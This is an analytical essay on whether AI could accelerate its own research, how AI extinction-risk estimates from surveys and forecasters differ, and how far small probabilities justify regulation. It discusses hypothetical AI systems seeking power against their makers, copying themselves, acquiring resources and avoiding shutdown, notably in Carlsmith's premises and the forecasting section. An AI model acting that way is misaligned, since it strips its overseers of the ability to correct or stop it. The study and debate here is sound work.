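| How much each doubling speeds up research | r | Time to 2 doublings | Time to 10 doublings | Time to 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.8 years | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 2 times | 1 | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.33 | 2.3 years | 50 years | 943 years |

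If r is 0.8, the waiting times are 1, 0.8, 0.64 years and so on, and their total never exceeds 5 years. The model predicts infinitely many doublings within that time, though physical limits would stop a real system long before that. If r is 1.33, AI still helps with its own improvement at every step, but progress slows almost to nothing. Good noticed that s would be greater than 1, but an explosion requires s to be greater than d.

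The first two doublings take about two years in every row, so we cannot tell from a few years of rapid progress which row we are in. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. AI development could pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress could also be fast without passing it.

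### What the evidence from 2026 suggests

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate d for current AI research. In recent years, research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Laboratories have therefore had to about double their effort each time efficiency doubled to keep up the same pace, which makes d about 2.

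Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared. A gain of 4.5 points therefore makes research about 1.5 times as productive, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. They calculate that progress could sustain its own acceleration if each point added at least 15 per cent to research productivity.

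This is the best reason to think that no explosion has begun, but the estimate is very rough. It relies on widely varying reports of how much AI helps engineers. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9 per cent has been rising. Their calculation leaves out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on more computers. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists who worked on the estimate called it a first draft and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

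Anthropic said in September that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. Even if that work had taken no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, 100 hours of work would have shrunk to 74, making research only 1.35 times as fast. The growth in Claude's share matters more than its current level, because at 90 per cent the same calculation would make research ten times as fast.

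OpenAI published a chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), showing that its median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart does not measure how much more its researchers discover. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first, but people still have to pick the rest.

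Also in September, more than twenty researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Such extrapolations assume that obstacles do not grow faster than the ability to overcome them, which Thorstad disputes.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving nearly as fast at work that is harder to check. Such a system would be much less dangerous than the machine Good described. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if systems can build their own successors, people may find it harder to keep control of them, which makes monitoring more important.

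### What would settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that AI companies could publish without giving away their methods. These include how fast software efficiency is growing, how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could also give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or computing power and compare their progress. A simpler experiment would be to withhold a new model from half the teams for a few months. If each new model raised research productivity by more than the last, and efficiency began to double faster without more computing power, that would be strong evidence against Thorstad's case. If Claude came to lead 80 per cent of the work and the doubling time hardly changed, his comparison of AI research to a fishing pond would look accurate.

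Researchers could test Hanania's claim by asking each new generation of models to forecast elections, wars and prices a month, a year and five years ahead, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. If the models kept improving at one-month forecasts but stopped improving at one-year forecasts, researchers would have found a limit on how far ahead intelligence can predict events. A machine would then struggle to carry out a long plan unless it could keep correcting it.

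Governments could test the checkpoints by requiring banks, hospitals and power companies to work without AI for one day every year. If a hospital asked to be excused because nobody on its staff could still do the work, we would know it had already passed a checkpoint.

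## How probable extinction is, and why estimates differ

Someone who is unsure whether AI will speed up its own improvement, or whether people would react in time, can still try to estimate the overall danger as a probability. Published estimates range from a fraction of 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent, partly because people have answered different questions.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

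The most quoted figures come from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023 the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

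So the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People who are guessing tend to pick round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The spread of the answers is more informative than the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but sees none here.

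AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. But staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared.

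Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way inflates the danger. AI Impacts asked three versions of the question, with a mean answer of 18.2 per cent across all three, and small changes in wording made little difference. But all three versions asked about the same outcome. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about disinformation.

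Elsewhere in the survey, the wording of questions greatly affected the answers. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every *occupation* could be automated, they gave even odds by 2098. An occupation is presumably a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent when asked an adapted version of the extinction question. People who attend an event about existential risk are not typical. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led the audience to imagine a world where nobody tries to prevent the disaster.

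Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got an answer of 10 per cent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). He warns that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys. Asking a chatbot may therefore not be an independent check on the researchers' 10 per cent.

### What forecasters say

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The Irish Times reports that their median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that AI experts in the same tournament gave about 3 per cent.

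The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. The institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, and asked separately about slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
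|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

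The last two rows show how much the estimates depend on the speed of progress. The same experts' estimates are five times as high when they assume that AI will match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. Two experts who agree on how dangerous such a system would be could therefore give very different overall estimates because one expects it much sooner.

Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey thought it at least 81 per cent likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30 per cent or less. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI solved one about 14 years before that date. That would be a reason to trust the doubters less about the speed of AI progress, though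 it wouldn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

Some alarming estimates concern disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts thought 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In that study, a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a bad enough computer failure could qualify without killing anyone.

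### The same percentage over different periods

Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Hinton gave no deadline for his 10 per cent in the remark newspapers quoted, while Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" was for the next decade. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years would grow to about 54 per cent by 2100, while a 10 per cent chance by 2100 would mean only about 1.4 per cent in the next ten years.

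Deadlines also change as people repeat the numbers. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary above it uses "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to 2030. The Irish Times also used 2030, and credited the forecast to a whistleblower. The predicted outcome can change too. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW that the median surveyed researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the survey question also covered futures in which people survive but are left powerless.

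Alexander gives no date for his range of one in five to one in three. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 per cent chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will arrive after 2045 or never, so his range is not a prediction about the next few years.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Most of these estimates come without the reasoning behind them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, showed his reasoning in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He split his estimate for the period up to 2070 into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

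| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can affordably build very capable systems that make plans and understand how power works | 0.65 | 65% |
| Companies or governments have strong reasons to use them | 0.80 | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power against their makers' wishes are far more difficult to make than dangerous versions that still look useful | 0.40 | 21% |
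| Some systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 14% |
| They end up taking power from nearly everyone for good | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The breakdown shows where people disagree. Pinker would presumably accept the second premise but give the third a far lower probability. It also shows that progress alone can raise the total, even if we learn nothing new about alignment. If progress made us certain of the first two premises and we left the other four unchanged, the total would rise from 5.1 to 9.9 per cent.

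But the total is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving all six factors divides it by 64, to about 0.08 per cent, while setting each factor to 0.9 raises it to about 53 per cent. Few people could say with confidence that 0.4 is a better estimate for the fifth premise than 0.2, and modest differences of this kind on every premise are enough to explain the gap between a superforecaster's estimate and an alarmed insider's.

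### Whether multiplying steps misleads

If we split any event into enough steps and give each a moderate probability, the product will be tiny. Yudkowsky calls this common error the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are seldom willing to give a step a probability as high as 0.99, and they often forget that the probability of each later step should assume the earlier ones have happened.

For example, suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds, and that disaster requires three steps. If alignment is hard, each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of each step is 45 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives about 9 per cent. But the true probability of disaster is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, or about 26 per cent. This is higher because if the first two steps happen, alignment is almost certainly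 hard, so the third will probably happen too.

Carlsmith's method allows for this, since he made each probability conditional on the earlier premises. It is unclear whether he or anyone else can really imagine a world where those premises have come true. His list also covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as gradual dependence, which doesn't require a trillion-dollar disaster first. In his review of the report, Nate Soares put the probability of catastrophe at more than 77 per cent.

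Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that six steps are too few. A machine might also have to obtain robots, keep its plans secret and defeat rival AI systems. Adding two more steps, each with even odds, would cut Carlsmith's estimate from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. However, the fifth premise, which he puts at 0.40, already covers everything people might do to stop the machine. A sceptic who adds "governments fail to react" as a further step without changing that figure counts the same obstacle twice. It would be better to argue that 0.40 is too high.

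### What concerned and sceptical forecasters learned from each other

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The two groups remained far apart after their discussions. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

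The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

Sceptics who barely change their estimates in response to new evidence are less stubborn than they seem. To move from 0.12 per cent to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A worrying laboratory result is much weaker evidence than that, since many safe worlds would produce one too.

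The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes could occur.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the same question by using language models to break down what guests had said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then compared the reasoning behind every opposing pair, looking for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

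About 40 per cent of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent about what will happen, 19 per cent about present facts, and only 11 per cent about values. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, and found that both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and thinks that good AI systems can contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects no second chance.

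The charge of anthropomorphism was a minor theme. Six optimistic arguments relied on the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, while ten relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. But podcast guests are not a representative sample, and for about three-quarters of all conclusions the models had to supply premises that speakers left unstated. The result is more convincing because the adversarial collaboration, whose live participants could explain themselves, also found that values were not the main source of disagreement.

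### Whether the numbers mean anything

Pinker thinks figures like these express moods in numerical form. In his November essay, he remarked that under Alexander's range, extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike by calculating orbits. Nobody has a tested method of either kind for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on a vague fear makes it look like the product of such a method. They don't oppose forecasting, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

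A good forecasting record on other questions helps only a little in judging estimates of extinction. Suppose we could watch 100 separate dangers of a comparable kind. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent were the right probability for each, we would see no disasters about 68 per cent of the time. If the experts' 3 per cent were right, we would see none about 5 per cent of the time. We would need roughly 100 cases to tell which estimate was better, but we have only one, and if it ended in extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

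Harford describes a partial way round this, a new project in which AI forecasters predict a range of AI disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. We can check whether the smaller disasters happen, and so learn whether a forecaster exaggerates those risks. That may not tell us whether the forecaster is right about extinction, which might come about in a quite different way. The project puts the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent.

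The usual reply to Pinker is that a government has to choose a policy even if it refuses to estimate the probability of extinction. If it lets companies build whatever they like, it is acting as if the danger were small or nothing would reduce it. This reply works equally well against people who treat "we don't know" as a reason to carry on and people who treat it as a reason to stop, but it doesn't make the existing estimates any more accurate.

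### How far a small probability justifies precaution

Suppose some safety rules would cost the world $500 billion and remove a tenth of whatever extinction risk there is. About 8 billion people are alive.

| Chance of extinction without the rules | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | $6,250 |
| 1% | 8 million | $62,500 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $625,000 |
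| 0.01% | 80,000 | $6.25 million |

American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million to prevent one expected death. By that standard the rules would be worth having even in the bottom row, so the dispute between 0.38 and 10 per cent would not change the decision. A reader made a similar point in reply to Hanania, writing that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction should lead to much the same policy.

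The strongest objection is that we know as little about the rules' effects as about the danger. The table assumes that the rules remove a tenth of the risk, but they might increase it, for example by slowing the most careful companies while reckless ones catch up. If there is a 60 per cent chance that they cut the risk by a tenth and a 40 per cent chance that they raise it by a tenth, the expected benefit falls by four-fifths. At even odds it falls to zero, however bad extinction would be, because higher stakes increase the possible harm from the rules as much as the possible benefit.

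Delay can also cause deaths. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent 2 per cent of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 1.2 million more deaths, which is more than the rules would prevent if the risk were 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

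These objections are strongest against a long halt to AI development, which would be expensive and might backfire. They are much weaker against sealed test networks, outside audits and a duty to report incidents, which a government can justify without settling on a probability of extinction. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to seal its network properly in July even if the chance of extinction was zero. To justify a ban, a government would need a much better argument than the median estimate from a survey.

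Low forecasts do not show that rules are unnecessary, either, because forecasters may be expecting rules to be passed. The institute's experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10 per cent without strong rules and 1 per cent with them, and gives the rules an 80 per cent chance of being passed. She will report a risk of 2.8 per cent. If legislators decide from her figure that the rules are unnecessary and don't pass them, the risk will be 10 per cent.
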